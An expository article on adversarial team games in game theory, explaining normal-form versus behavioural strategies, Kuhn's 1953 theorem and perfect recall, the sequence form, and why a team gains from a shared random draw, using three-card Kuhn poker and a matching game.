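# Behavioural strategies, normal-form plans and correlation within a team in imperfect-information games

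## Hidden information, plans and teams: the concepts needed

An adversarial team game is a zero-sum game between a team, whose members all receive the same payoff, and an opponent or opposing team. Teammates need no incentive to cooperate, but each sees something the others don't, such as a hand of cards, and can't privately share it during play. The team must also randomise its moves, because an opponent could exploit predictable ones. Each member can randomise independently at each decision, or the team can randomise once before the game to choose what every member will do in every situation that might arise. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that these two methods are equivalent for a single player who never forgets what they have seen or done, but they are not equivalent for a team.

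Von Stengel and Koller began the study of such teams in 1997 with games in which each player chooses once, without seeing the others' choices. Celli and Gatti (2018), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, extended this work to games played move by move, where what each player has seen so far also matters.

### A card game with two partners

The usual model of a game with several moves is the extensive-form game, which is a tree. Play starts at the root. Each branching point belongs to one player, who picks a branch, and each end point, or outcome, gives every player a payoff. Some branching points belong to chance, an imaginary player who picks with fixed probabilities that everyone knows. For example, shuffling and dealing a deck is a chance move.

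Three-player Kuhn poker is a small example, and Ganzfried (2026) gives its rules in *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*. Each player puts one chip into the pot and receives one card. Player 1 acts first and may check (stay in without betting) or bet one more chip. As long as nobody has bet, the next player has the same choice. Once somebody bets, each of the other two in turn must either call, by matching the chip, or fold and give up the hand. There are no raises, and the highest card among the players who haven't folded wins the pot. Ganzfried uses four cards. Using only three (Jack, Queen, King) keeps the same rules and makes the game tree smaller. The dealer then deals the whole deck, in one of six equally likely ways.

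This becomes a team game if players 2 and 3 share their winnings and losses. *Enhanced Equilibria-Solving via Private Information Pre-Branch Structure in Adversarial Team Games* (2024) uses the same arrangement, with player 1 as the adversary. Suppose the three players hold Jack, Queen and King in that order. Players 1 and 2 check, player 3 bets, player 1 folds and player 2 calls. Player 3 takes a pot of five chips, two of them player 3's own, for a profit of three. Player 2 loses two chips and player 1 loses one. Player 2's two chips went to their partner, so the team gains only the one chip that player 1 lost. The game is zero-sum in the sense that the partners' total payoff and player 1's payoff add up to zero at every outcome.

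Suppose player 2 holds the Queen. Player 1 might hold the Jack and player 3 the King, or the other way round. The tree has a separate position for each deal, but player 2 cannot tell them apart and so must treat them alike. A group of positions that a player cannot tell apart is called an information set. In the three-card game, each information set contains two positions, one for each way of placing the two unseen cards. Information sets are part of the rules, just as the moves are. *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) illustrates this with variations on two-player Kuhn poker. If the dealer shows player 1 the other player's card, the moves stay the same but player 1's information sets split.

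Each player in the three-player game can face four betting situations with each card, so each has 12 information sets, with two actions at each. Every player also has perfect recall, which means they never forget their earlier observations or actions. Formally, all positions in one information set must share the same record of that player's earlier information sets and actions (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*).

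### Plans, and two ways to randomise

A normal-form plan, or plan for short, names one action at each of a player's information sets. Here is a plan for player 3.

| Player 3's card | 1 checks, 2 checks | 1 checks, 2 bets | 1 bets, 2 folds | 1 bets, 2 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | bet | fold | fold | fold |
| Queen | check | fold | call | fold |
| King | bet | call | call | call |

The table covers every contingency, including the eight cells that the deal will rule out, so someone else could use it to play for Player 3 without consulting them.

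To be unpredictable, a player can randomise over whole plans at the outset or over actions at each information set, as Maschler, Solan and Zamir explain in *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem*. A normal-form strategy, which many authors call a "mixed strategy", is a probability distribution over one player's plans. For example, player 3 might write out a second table that differs from the first only in having "check" instead of "bet" in the top left cell, and toss a coin before the deal to choose between them. A behavioural strategy is a separate probability distribution at each information set, with independent draws. Player 3 keeps one table with a probability in each cell, such as "bet with probability 1/2" in the top left, and tosses the coin only on reaching that information set. In this example, nobody watching the game could tell which method player 3 was using.

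A joint plan for the team consists of one plan for player 2 and one for player 3, and a coordinated strategy is a probability distribution over joint plans. Farina, Celli and colleagues, in *Ex ante coordination in team games*, describe it in terms of a coordination device that draws one joint plan just before play. Each partner then follows their own half of the plan. The opponent may know the probabilities but doesn't see which joint plan is drawn.

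### One shared draw against two private ones

Having each partner draw a plan at random is different from having the partners draw a joint plan at random, though the two are easy to confuse. The card game illustrates the difference.

Suppose player 1 has checked and player 2 always bets with the King. Player 2 must still decide whether to bet with the Jack, and player 3, holding the Queen, must decide whether to call or fold if player 2 bets. Before the deal, the partners toss one coin. On heads, player 2 will bet the Jack and player 3 will fold the Queen. On tails, player 2 will check the Jack and player 3 will call with the Queen. These plans are not meant as good poker. If each partner instead tossed a private coin to choose between the same two actions, their choices would be independent.

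| Cards of players 1, 2, 3 | What the partners do | One shared coin | Two private coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| King, Jack, Queen | 2 checks | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| King, Jack, Queen | 2 bets, 3 folds | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| King, Jack, Queen | 2 bets, 3 calls | 0 | 1/4 |
| Jack, King, Queen | 2 bets, 3 folds | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Jack, King, Queen | 2 bets, 3 calls | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Biasing the private coins doesn't help. To match the shared coin, player 3 must call half the time when player 2 has the King. But player 3 can't see whether a bet comes from the King or the Jack, so player 3 will also call half the time when player 2 bets with the Jack, which never happens with the shared coin. Drawing whole plans in advance instead of using behavioural strategies doesn't help either if the partners draw separately. The probability of any joint plan is then the product of the probabilities of player 2's half and player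 3's half, and no such product gives the probabilities in the column for one shared coin. The partners therefore have to draw their complete plans together.

A shared random draw sometimes gives a team no advantage over private ones. Suppose the partners want to bluff some of the time, where a bluff is a bet with the Jack when nobody has bet yet. They could toss one coin to decide which of them will bluff, or each could toss a private coin to decide whether to bluff. The two schemes give different distributions over joint plans: with private coins, both partners plan to bluff a quarter of the time, and neither does another quarter of the time. But because the deck has only one Jack, at most one partner's plan to bluff or not comes into play in any hand, and that partner bluffs with probability 1/2 under either scheme.

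Two strategies related in this way are realisation equivalent, meaning that each outcome has the same probability under both, against every opponent strategy. The probability of an outcome is the product of a factor from chance, a factor from the opponent and a factor from the team. The team's factor is the probability that its strategy supplies all of the team's actions on the path to that outcome. If this factor is the same for both strategies at each outcome, they are realisation equivalent, so there is no need to check each opponent strategy separately.

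### What a team can guarantee

Write *u*(*x*, *y*) for the team's expected payoff when the team plays strategy *x* and the opponent plays *y*. The cautious way to judge *x* is by its worst case, the minimum of *u*(*x*, *y*) over all *y*. The team's guaranteed value, or maxmin, is the best worst case available:

max over *x* of (min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*)).

The maxmin value depends on which strategies *x* may range over. Coordinated strategies include every pair of behavioural strategies, so the maxmin over coordinated strategies is at least as high as the maxmin over pairs.

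Simple arithmetic shows that the value of three-card Kuhn poker is zero. Suppose both partners never bet and call only with the King. If player 1 has the King, player 1 wins the partners' two antes, the chips they put in at the start. If player 1 has the Jack or the Queen, one of the partners has the King, so player 1 loses one chip by checking and two by betting. The best player 1 can average is (2 − 1 − 1)/3 = 0, so the team can guarantee zero. Player 1 can follow the same rule, winning at least two chips with the King and losing exactly one otherwise, and so can also guarantee an average of at least zero. This holds however the partners randomise, so a shared coin does not help the team in this game. Three-card Kuhn poker can illustrate the different kinds of strategy, but another game is needed to show a gain from the shared coin.

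Maxmin suits a team better than the more familiar Nash equilibrium because it maximises over the team's strategies as a whole. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. As Carminati and colleagues note, two teammates can be stuck in one even though both would profit from switching together. Suppose two partners score only by making the same choice, and score more by both going left than by both going right. If both go right, neither can do better by switching alone, although both would do better by going left.

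### Who may talk, and when

Celli and Gatti distinguish three settings according to what teammates can say to one another.

With no communication, the members randomise independently. Under the standard definition, they still play the combination of behavioural strategies that is best for the team as a whole, so player 2 knows how often player 3 will call but not the result of player 3's randomisation. Celli and Gatti give the example of security agencies that protect the same site but, for organisational reasons, can't share information.

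If the members can communicate only before play, they can settle everything in advance, including a random draw of a joint plan. This is the setting of the coordination device (Celli and Gatti call it a correlation device). The members need no incentive to follow the draw because, as Farina and colleagues point out, they share whatever the team gains. In the usual theory of correlated play, by contrast, each player has to find it worthwhile to follow the recommendation.

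With private communication during play, members can also report what they see to a mediator as the game goes on, and the mediator tells each of them what to do next. In three-card Kuhn poker, partners who could tell each other their cards would know player 1's card for certain, though by the argument above even this would earn them nothing. Celli and Gatti show what such a channel adds with a player they call a spy, who sees the opponent's move but has no real choices to make. Suppose the team wins only if another member, who has not seen the opponent's move, picks the same one. With a private channel, the spy reports the move and the team always wins. If the members can only agree on a plan before play, the spy doesn't help, because they can't know in advance what the spy will see.

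Each setting lets a team do everything the more restricted ones allow, so the value the team can guarantee never falls from no communication to agreement in advance to private talk. Agreement before play is the main case below, and its standard example is the defenders' play at Bridge. After the bidding, one player, the declarer, plays against two defenders. The defenders may agree on tactics beforehand, but once play starts they can communicate only through the cards they play, which the declarer also sees. Farina and colleagues also give the examples of poker players who collude against a chosen victim and bidders at an auction where talking during the sale is illegal.

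### How many plans there are

A behavioural strategy takes few numbers to describe. In three-card Kuhn poker, a player has 12 information sets with two actions each. One probability specifies the player's behaviour at each set, so the two partners need 24 probabilities in total.

The table above has 12 cells with two options each, so player 3 has 2¹² = 4,096 plans. Player 2 has the same number. Any plan of one partner can be combined with any plan of the other, which gives 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 joint plans. A coordinated strategy assigns a probability to each joint plan, whereas two separate normal-form strategies need only 4,096 probabilities each.

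Some of these plans differ only in instructions that are never used. If player 2 bets after player 1 checks, player 2 will not act again in that hand, so the plan's instructions for answering a later bet by player 3 have no effect. Merging such plans leaves player 2 with 10 ways of playing each card, and so 1,000 reduced plans. Player 3 never acts twice in a hand and keeps all 4,096, so there are still 4,096,000 reduced joint plans. With the four-card deck, Ganzfried counts 16 information sets per player, so the partners' behavioural strategies grow from 24 probabilities to 32, while the number of unreduced joint plans rises 256-fold, to about 4.3 billion.

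The three-card game tree has only 78 outcomes, because each of the six deals allows 13 betting sequences. Two coordinated strategies are realisation equivalent if they make the same contribution to the probability of each outcome, even if they assign different probabilities to the 16,777,216 joint plans.

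## Kuhn's theorem of 1953: when plans and local choices are equivalent

A behavioural strategy for player 3 in three-card Kuhn poker is a list of 12 probabilities, whereas a normal-form strategy is a list of 4,096. The shorter list is better for computing a strategy if it leaves nothing out, but at first it seems to. A player who draws a whole plan can make one decision depend on another, for instance by choosing only between "bet at once" and "check, then call". It is not obvious how a player who draws separately at each information set could do the same.

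Harold Kuhn settled the question for single players in *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information* (1953), the paper that also introduced information sets. He proved that, for a player with perfect recall, every normal-form strategy has a realisation-equivalent behavioural strategy. Such a player loses nothing by randomising one decision at a time, even if the other players have imperfect recall.

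John Nash had proved that every finite game has an equilibrium in normal-form strategies. *Foundations of Extensive Form Games* (Sakos, 2025) notes that a game may have none in behavioural strategies, but that Kuhn's theorem converts Nash's equilibrium into a behavioural one if all players have perfect recall.

### What a player has to remember

Kuhn described perfect recall as a property of the rules, which allow each player to remember everything they knew and chose at their earlier moves. Formally, as before, all positions in an information set must share the same record, which lists the player's earlier information sets in order with the action taken at each. Foo and Schipper (2025), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, show that this condition is equivalent to an older definition by Reinhard Selten, which requires that if one position in an information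 set comes after action *a* at some earlier information set of the same player, then so does every other position in it.

A player can have perfect recall without knowing the full state of the game. Suppose player 1 checks, player 2 checks with the Queen, player 3 bets and player 1 folds. Player 2 doesn't know which of the others has the King, but perfect recall holds because player 2's record is the same in both cases, a single check with the Queen.

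Now suppose player 2 had to put the card away after checking and could no longer remember it. The information set where player 2 decides whether to call would then contain positions with different records, because checking with the Queen and checking with the Jack happen at different information sets. Forgetting an observation therefore breaks perfect recall, just as forgetting an action does. Some definitions, including Sakos's, mention only the player's actions. They are equivalent because actions at different information sets are labelled differently, so "check with the Queen" and "check with the Jack" are two actions.

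### The conversion formula

A plan *allows* an information set *I* if, at each of the player's earlier information sets on the way to *I*, it prescribes the action that leads there. Such a plan does not prevent play from reaching *I*, but whether play does so also depends on chance and the other players.

A normal-form strategy gives each plan a probability, which serves as its weight. Let *W*(*I*) be the total weight of the plans that allow *I*, and *W*(*I*, *a*) the total weight of those that allow *I* and also name action *a* there. The equivalent behavioural strategy is

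probability of *a* at *I* = *W*(*I*, *a*) / *W*(*I*).

If *W*(*I*) is zero, the player never arrives at *I*, and any probabilities will do. Foo and Schipper suggest making all actions equally likely.

The formula is a conditional probability. Once the player reaches *I*, an observer who knows the normal-form strategy but not which plan the player drew can rule out every plan that would have led elsewhere. The formula gives the probability of *a* among the plans that remain.

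For example, suppose player 2 holds the Queen after a check from player 1 and draws a plan at random. With probability 1/2 the plan bets at once, with probability 1/4 it checks and calls any later bet, and with probability 1/4 it checks and folds to any later bet. If player 2 has checked and player 3 has bet, we exclude the plans that bet at once because they don't allow this information set, even though they too contain an instruction for answering a later bet. The remaining plans have total probability 1/2, and those that call have probability 1/4, so player 2 should call with probability (1/4)/(1/2) = 1/2. This doesn't depend on how often player 3 bets.

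### One person, two choices

A smaller example shows how one decision can depend on another. One person chooses A or B and then, remembering that choice, chooses C or D. The three information sets are the start, the position after A and the position after B. AC denotes any plan that specifies A and then C, regardless of what it specifies after B. AD, BC and BD are defined similarly.

Before starting, the person tosses a fair coin and follows AC on heads and BD on tails.

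| Information set | Plans in use that allow it | Their weight | Local choice from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | AC and BD | 1 | A or B, each with probability 1/2 |
| After A | AC | 1/2 | C with probability (1/2) / (1/2) = 1 |
| After B | BD | 1/2 | D with probability (1/2) / (1/2) = 1 |

The behavioural strategy is to choose A or B with equal probability, then always C after A and D after B. Both strategies end in AC half the time and in BD half the time. The two choices remain dependent because the person knows the first when making the second, and can use it as a record of how the coin fell.

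The formula also works when the second choice is still random after the first. Suppose the weights are 1/2 on AC, 1/6 on AD, 1/12 on BC and 1/4 on BD. The person chooses A with probability 2/3, and chooses C with probability 3/4 after A and 1/4 after B. Multiplying the probabilities along each path recovers the original weights, for example 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 for AC.

Behavioural strategies save very little here, since the person has only four distinct ways to play. They save much more when a player reaches information sets through chance or other players' moves. In the poker game, player 2's ways of playing the three cards multiply to give 1,000 reduced plans, while a behavioural strategy needs only four local probabilities per card, or 12 in total.

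### The proof, and where memory comes in

The two strategies are realisation equivalent if the player's own factor in the probability of each outcome is the same under both. Under the normal-form strategy, the factor for an outcome *z* is *W*(*z*), the total weight of the plans that allow *z*. Under the behavioural strategy, it is the product of the player's local probabilities along the path to *z*. Foo and Schipper's proof, which follows the usual textbook one, shows that these factors are equal.

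We first check that the formula gives one set of probabilities for each information set. This is the step that uses perfect recall. An information set usually contains several positions. If different plans allowed different positions, the formula could give a different answer at each, and the player could not act on the difference because they cannot tell the positions apart. With perfect recall, all the positions have the same record. A plan allows a position exactly when it agrees with the record, so the same plans allow all of them. The probabilities also sum to one, because each plan that allows *I* specifies exactly one action there.

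The rest is cancellation. Suppose the path to *z* takes the player through information sets *I*₁, *I*₂ and *I*₃, with actions *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃. The product of the local probabilities is

*W*(*I*₁, *a*₁)/*W*(*I*₁) × *W*(*I*₂, *a*₂)/*W*(*I*₂) × *W*(*I*₃, *a*₃)/*W*(*I*₃).

The plans that allow *I*₂ are exactly those that allow *I*₁ and prescribe *a*₁ there, so *W*(*I*₁, *a*₁) = *W*(*I*₂), and the first numerator cancels the second denominator. The second numerator cancels the third denominator in the same way. This leaves *W*(*I*₃, *a*₃)/*W*(*I*₁), whose numerator is *W*(*z*) and whose denominator is 1 because every plan allows the player's first information set. A longer path has more terms to cancel. If *W*(*z*) is zero, one of the local probabilities on the path is also zero, so the two factors still agree.

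### What goes wrong when the player forgets

If the person in the two-step example forgets the first choice before making the second, the information sets after A and after B merge into one. For the coin-toss strategy, the formula gives C probability 1 at the position after A and probability 0 at the position after B, and the person cannot follow both.

No other behavioural strategy works. Let *p* be the probability of A and *q* the probability of C. The coin-toss strategy never leads to A then D, so *p*(1 − *q*) = 0, and never to B then C, so (1 − *p*)*q* = 0. The only solutions are *p* = *q* = 1, which always gives AC, and *p* = *q* = 0, which always gives BD. The open textbook *Game Theory* (2015) makes the same point with a one-player tree in which no behavioural strategy gives the four end points probabilities 1/2, 0, 0 and 1/2.

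A forgetful player can carry out the coin-toss strategy as long as they keep the plan they drew. If they write it on a slip of paper, they can read "D" from it without remembering having chosen B. Foo and Schipper argue that a forgetful player who mixes "left after left" with "right after right" can't carry out the strategy, because by the second move the player no longer knows which way they went. But normal-form strategies assume that the player keeps the plan, even if they forget everything else.

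Kuhn also proved that perfect recall is necessary. If every decision offers at least two actions, and every normal-form strategy of a player has a behavioural equivalent, then that player has perfect recall. Foo and Schipper remark that most textbooks omit this result, as do Kuhn's own lecture notes.

The argument generalises the example of the forgetful person. Without perfect recall, some information set *I* contains a position *h* that comes after action *a* at an earlier information set *J*, and a position *h*′ that doesn't. Let *d* be an action at *I*, and suppose the player mixes equally between two plans. The first allows *h* and names an action other than *d* at *I*. The second allows *h*′, names *d* at *I*, and rules out *h* by naming an action other than *a* at *J*. The player can then reach *h* but never takes *d* there, so an equivalent behavioural strategy would have to give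 *d* probability zero throughout *I*. But the player sometimes takes *d* at *h*′, so no behavioural strategy is equivalent to the mixture. In the forgetful person's case, the two plans are AC and BD, and *d* is D.

False memories can break this equivalence, just as forgetting can. Foo and Schipper study games in which players may be unaware that certain moves exist. In one of their examples, player 2 chooses between *a* and *b*, and after *b* chooses between *a*′ and *b*′. Player 1 also has a move that player 2 is unaware of, which leads directly to player 2's second choice. If player 1 makes that move, player 2 sees no other explanation for being there and wrongly concludes that they played *b*.

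Suppose player 2 mixes equally between the plan that names *a* and *a*′ and the plan that names *b* and *b*′. After actually playing *b*, player 2 always chooses *b*′, but after player 1's unforeseen move, player 2 chooses *b*′ only half the time. The two situations look identical to player 2, so no single local probability of *b*′ matches both. Player 2 has forgotten nothing, and the example satisfies Foo and Schipper's definition of perfect recall. To restore the theorem, they add a condition called nondelusion, which rules out such false beliefs about past play.

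### From local probabilities back to plans

Converting a behavioural strategy to a normal-form one is easier than the reverse. The player makes all the local draws before the game, and the results together form a plan. The probability of a plan is the product of the local probabilities of the actions it names.

Suppose again that the person has a good memory, and that they choose A with probability 2/3, then C with probability 3/4 after A and 1/4 after B. Two complete plans lead to AC. Both specify A, then C after A, but one specifies C after B and the other specifies D. Their total probability is 2/3 × 3/4 × (1/4 + 3/4) = 1/2. The path AC doesn't pass through the information set after B, so that set contributes a factor of one. Sakos's general proof is the same calculation with more information sets.

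This conversion requires only that no path crosses the same information set twice, so that each draw along the path has its own entry in the plan. The player need not remember earlier choices. A player who can reach the same information set twice in one play is called absent-minded. Perfect recall rules this out, because the player's record at the second visit would include the first visit and so differ from the record at the first.

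A driver who has to pass two identical junctions, and can't tell at either one whether they have already passed the other, is absent-minded in this sense. A plan for this driver has a single entry, "turn off" or "carry on". A driver following "turn off" leaves the road at the first junction, and one following "carry on" never leaves it, so a driver using any mixture of the two plans never turns off at the second junction. A driver who tosses a fair coin at each junction turns off at the second one a quarter of the time. If the second turn-off is the way home, tossing the coin is better than any plan. In this case the behavioural strategy has no equivalent mixture of plans. Maschler and colleagues also treat this failure separately from the one caused by ordinary forgetting.

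Aliprantis, Glycopantis and Muir (2009), in *On mixed and behavioural strategies*, consider games without absent-mindedness, meaning that no path meets an information set more than once. Carminati and colleagues make a slightly stronger assumption, that all positions in an information set lie equally deep in the tree, so players always know how many moves have been made. Under either assumption, normal-form strategies can achieve anything that behavioural strategies can, even for a player with imperfect recall.

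### The sequence form

Behavioural strategies are short but awkward to optimise. The probability of an outcome is a product of local probabilities, so the expected payoff contains terms such as *p* × *q*. In a normal-form strategy, the expected payoff is a weighted sum, but the number of weights is exponential. The sequence form is as short as a behavioural strategy and keeps the weighted sum. I. V. Romanovskii found it in 1962. Bernhard von Stengel later rediscovered it and, in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies* (1996), proposed it as a replacement for the normal form, with linear instead of exponential complexity.

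A sequence is the list of a player's own actions up to some point in the game, starting from the empty sequence ∅. Each sequence *s* gets a variable *x*(*s*), the total weight of the plans that contain all its actions. For the person who remembers the first choice, the variables must be non-negative and satisfy

*x*(∅) = 1
*x*(A) + *x*(B) = *x*(∅)
*x*(AC) + *x*(AD) = *x*(A)
*x*(BC) + *x*(BD) = *x*(B).

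There is one equation for the empty sequence and one for each information set. The coin-toss strategy sets *x*(A), *x*(B), *x*(AC) and *x*(BD) to 1/2, and *x*(AD) and *x*(BC) to 0. Dividing a sequence's value by the value of the sequence it extends gives the local probability, such as *x*(AC)/*x*(A) = 1, as in Kuhn's formula. Every normal-form strategy gives a solution to the equations, and every solution gives a behavioural strategy. Player 3 in three-card Kuhn poker has 24 actions across 12 information sets, so describing that player's strategies takes 25 variables and 13 equations.

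In a two-player zero-sum game, let the vector *x* hold one player's variables and *y* the opponent's. The expected payoff is *x*ᵀ*Ay*, where the matrix *A* contains the payoff of each outcome multiplied by its probability under chance, in the row and column for the sequences that lead to it. If *x* is fixed, the opponent minimises a linear function subject to linear equations. The duality theorem of linear programming turns this minimisation into a maximisation with the same value, and the player's whole problem becomes one linear program:

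maximise *q*₀ subject to *Ex* = *e*, *x* ≥ 0 and *F*ᵀ*q* ≤ *A*ᵀ*x*.

*Ex* = *e* stands for the player's sequence equations, and *F* is the matrix of coefficients in the opponent's sequence equations. The vector *q* has one entry for each of the opponent's equations, and *q*₀, the entry for the empty sequence, is the payoff that the player can guarantee. The size of the program is proportional to the size of the game tree, so standard software can solve it efficiently.

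For very large games, researchers often use counterfactual regret minimisation instead. The algorithm plays the game against itself many times and adjusts the probabilities at each information set separately, according to how much better each action would have done. Perfect recall makes this possible because a player's information sets then form a tree of their own, with only one sequence leading to each. Carminati and colleagues attribute the success of both methods to perfect recall, and say researchers have applied such techniques to large games including poker, Stratego and Diplomacy.

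For the forgetful person, two sequences, A and B, lead to the same information set. The four equations above still hold, but a behavioural strategy must also make C equally likely after A and after B, so that *x*(AC)/*x*(A) = *x*(BC)/*x*(B) whenever both are defined. That condition isn't linear, so the method fails. Treating a team as a single player causes the same problem, because that player "forgets" what one member has seen whenever another member moves.

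## Why the equivalence fails for a team

The idea of treating a team as one player goes back to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), in which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern argued that the best model of people who share interests but can't communicate fully is a single forgetful player. Their example was Bridge, as Battigalli recounts in *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall* (1997). North and South make up one player, and the conventions they use to signal to each other are part of that player's strategy.

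Kuhn's 1953 paper did the opposite and divided a single player into agents, one for each information set, though he thought perfect recall made the agents unnecessary. Later theory mostly assumed perfect recall. Reinhard Selten wrote in 1975 that fully rational individuals must have it, but he excluded teams from this claim. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) returns to the older view and models the bidding in Bridge as a zero-sum game between two players with imperfect recall, North–South and East–West.

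### The coordinator

Carminati and colleagues call the merged player the coordinator and define it by relabelling the game tree. The moves, chance probabilities and information sets stay the same, but the coordinator now owns every team member's information sets and receives the sum of the members' payoffs.

The coordinator usually has imperfect recall. In three-card Kuhn poker, suppose player 1 has checked, player 2 has bet and player 3 holds the Queen. Player 3 can't tell whether player 2 has the King or the Jack, so both positions are in the same information set. But the coordinator's record is "bet with the King" in one and "bet with the Jack" in the other, so it has forgotten a card that it knew one move earlier. Neither partner has forgotten anything, since player 2 still knows the card and player 3 never did.

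The coordinator forgets only what has happened in the current play. As *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) points out, even a forgetful player always knows the full structure of the game. In the same way, teammates know the rules and what they agreed beforehand, but not what the others have seen since.

Each way for a team to play corresponds to a type of strategy for the coordinator.

| What the team does | The coordinator's strategy |
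|---|---|
| Follows one joint plan | A plan |
| Each member randomises independently at each decision | A behavioural strategy |
| The members draw a joint plan together | A normal-form strategy |

Private randomisation can therefore do everything that a shared draw can exactly when Kuhn's equivalence holds for the coordinator. By the converse of Kuhn's theorem, the equivalence fails whenever the coordinator has imperfect recall and every decision offers at least two actions. The coordinator has perfect recall only if each member, whenever they move, knows everything their teammates knew and did at earlier moves.

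Carminati and colleagues also translate in the opposite direction, from forgetful players to teams. They take a two-player zero-sum game with imperfect recall and assign each of a player's information sets to a different person, with the payoff shared equally. Each person moves at most once in any play, so they have nothing to forget, and their coordinator is the original forgetful player. For example, the forgetful person who chooses A or B and then C or D becomes two teammates, the second of whom can't see the first's choice.

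### The matching game

In *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games*, Farina, Celli and colleagues give these two teammates an opponent, who picks left or right. Player 1 then picks A or B, and player 2 picks C or D, each without seeing the earlier choices. (Players 1 and 2 are the team here, whereas player 1 was the adversary in the poker example.) The opponent loses whatever the team gains, and the team's payoffs are as follows.

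| Opponent's move | AC | AD | BC | BD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

To score, the partners have to agree, by playing AC or BD, and guess the opponent's move. If they toss a fair coin before the game and play AC on heads and BD on tails, they always agree, and the opponent can't predict which pair they will play.

Independent choices can't reproduce this, just as the forgetful person's local choices couldn't, and a simple condition shows which other distributions are out of reach. Let *p* be the probability that player 1 picks A and *q* the probability that player 2 picks C. If the choices are independent,

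P(AC) × P(BD) = *pq* × (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)
P(AD) × P(BC) = *p*(1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*)*q*.

The same four factors appear on the right in both lines, so independent choices always satisfy

P(AC) × P(BD) = P(AD) × P(BC).

For the shared coin, the left side is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and the right side is 0 × 0 = 0. A weaker correlation also breaks the condition. If the partners play AC and BD with probability 0.4 each, and AD and BC with probability 0.1 each, the left side is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and the right side is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

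Conversely, private coins can produce any distribution that satisfies the condition. P(A) × P(C) equals

[P(AC) + P(AD)] × [P(AC) + P(BC)].

The product P(A) × P(C) equals (P(AC) + P(AD)) × (P(AC) + P(BC)). When we multiply this out, the condition lets us replace P(AD) × P(BC) with P(AC) × P(BD). Factoring out P(AC) then leaves P(AC) + P(BC) + P(AD) + P(BD), which is 1. So P(AC) = P(A) × P(C), which means the two choices are independent.

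### What the shared coin is worth

If the partners choose independently, the team's expected payoff is 2*pq* when the opponent picks left and 2(1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) when the opponent picks right. The team is guaranteed only the smaller of the two. If both partners toss fair coins, each payoff is 1/2.

No other private coins guarantee more. The product of *pq* and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) is *p*(1 − *p*) × *q*(1 − *q*), which can't exceed 1/16 because neither *p*(1 − *p*) nor *q*(1 − *q*) can exceed 1/4. So *pq* and (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) can't both be greater than 1/4, and the team can't guarantee more than 1/2.

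With the shared coin, the team gets 2 half the time whichever side the opponent picks, so it guarantees an average of 1. No coordinated strategy can guarantee more, because if the opponent picks left and right with equal probability, AC and BD average 1, and AD and BC get 0.

| How the team plays | Payoff against left | Payoff against right | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always AC | 2 | 0 | 0 |
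| Private coins, with A and C each at probability 0.9 | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Private fair coins | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared fair coin | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Private randomisation makes partners harder to predict, both for the opponent and for each other. If they always play AC, they never disagree, but the opponent can pick correctly every time. If they each toss a private fair coin, the opponent can't exploit them, but they disagree half the time and score nothing when they do. The shared coin doubles the guaranteed payoff because it removes the disagreements without making the team predictable to the opponent.

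The team gains from the coin only because the opponent can respond to its strategy. If chance picked left or right with equal probability, the partners could average 1 by always playing AC. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) note in *Simplifying imperfect recall games* that a team without an opponent always has an optimal joint plan that involves no randomness, provided its coordinator isn't absent-minded. Choosing among joint plans at random can't improve on it, because the expected payoff is then an average of the individual plans' payoffs, which can't exceed the largest of them.

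In one example, teammates Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails after a die lands on 0, 1 or 2. They win by matching if the number is even and by differing if it is odd. Always matching wins two times in three, and they can't do better even in a version where Alice can tell a 2 from the other two numbers.

A team may gain nothing from a shared coin even when it faces an opponent, as in three-card Kuhn poker. Randomising separately leaves a team worse off only if the probabilities it can't produce that way would have guaranteed it a higher expected payoff.

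### Equilibrium among three people, but not between two players

Suppose the opponent and both partners in the matching game each choose by tossing a private fair coin. This is a Nash equilibrium among the three players, because none of them can gain by changing strategy alone. When the other two players toss coins, A and B are each worth 1/2 to player 1, C and D are each worth 1/2 to player 2, and the opponent loses 1/2 on average with either left or right.

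It is not an equilibrium of the game between the coordinator and the opponent, because the coordinator can change both partners' choices at once. If the opponent picks left half the time, switching both partners to AC raises the team's average from 1/2 to 1.

This two-player game has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. If the opponent picks left more often than right, the coordinator's best reply is to always play AC, and the opponent should then always pick right. If the opponent picks right more often, the best reply is to always play BD, and the opponent should then always pick left. If the opponent picks each side half the time, the coordinator's expected payoff is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), the probability that the partners agree. This reaches its maximum of 1 only if the coordinator always plays AC or always plays BD, and the opponent can then reduce the team's payoff to zero.

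With coordinated strategies, there is an equilibrium in which the partners toss their shared coin and the opponent picks each side half the time. Neither the team nor the opponent can improve on the expected payoff of 1. Carminati and colleagues explain that the usual guarantee that an equilibrium exists relies on the set of strategies being convex, meaning that any mixture of two strategies in the set is also in it. The coordinator's set of behavioural strategies isn't convex, because it includes always playing AC and always playing BD but not an equal mixture of the two.

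### Drawing whole plans separately gains nothing

Carminati, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) write in *A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games* that normal-form strategies can do arbitrarily better than behavioural ones for a team whose members have different information. These normal-form strategies belong to a coordinator, who draws a joint plan for the whole team. If the members draw their own plans separately, they gain nothing over behavioural strategies.

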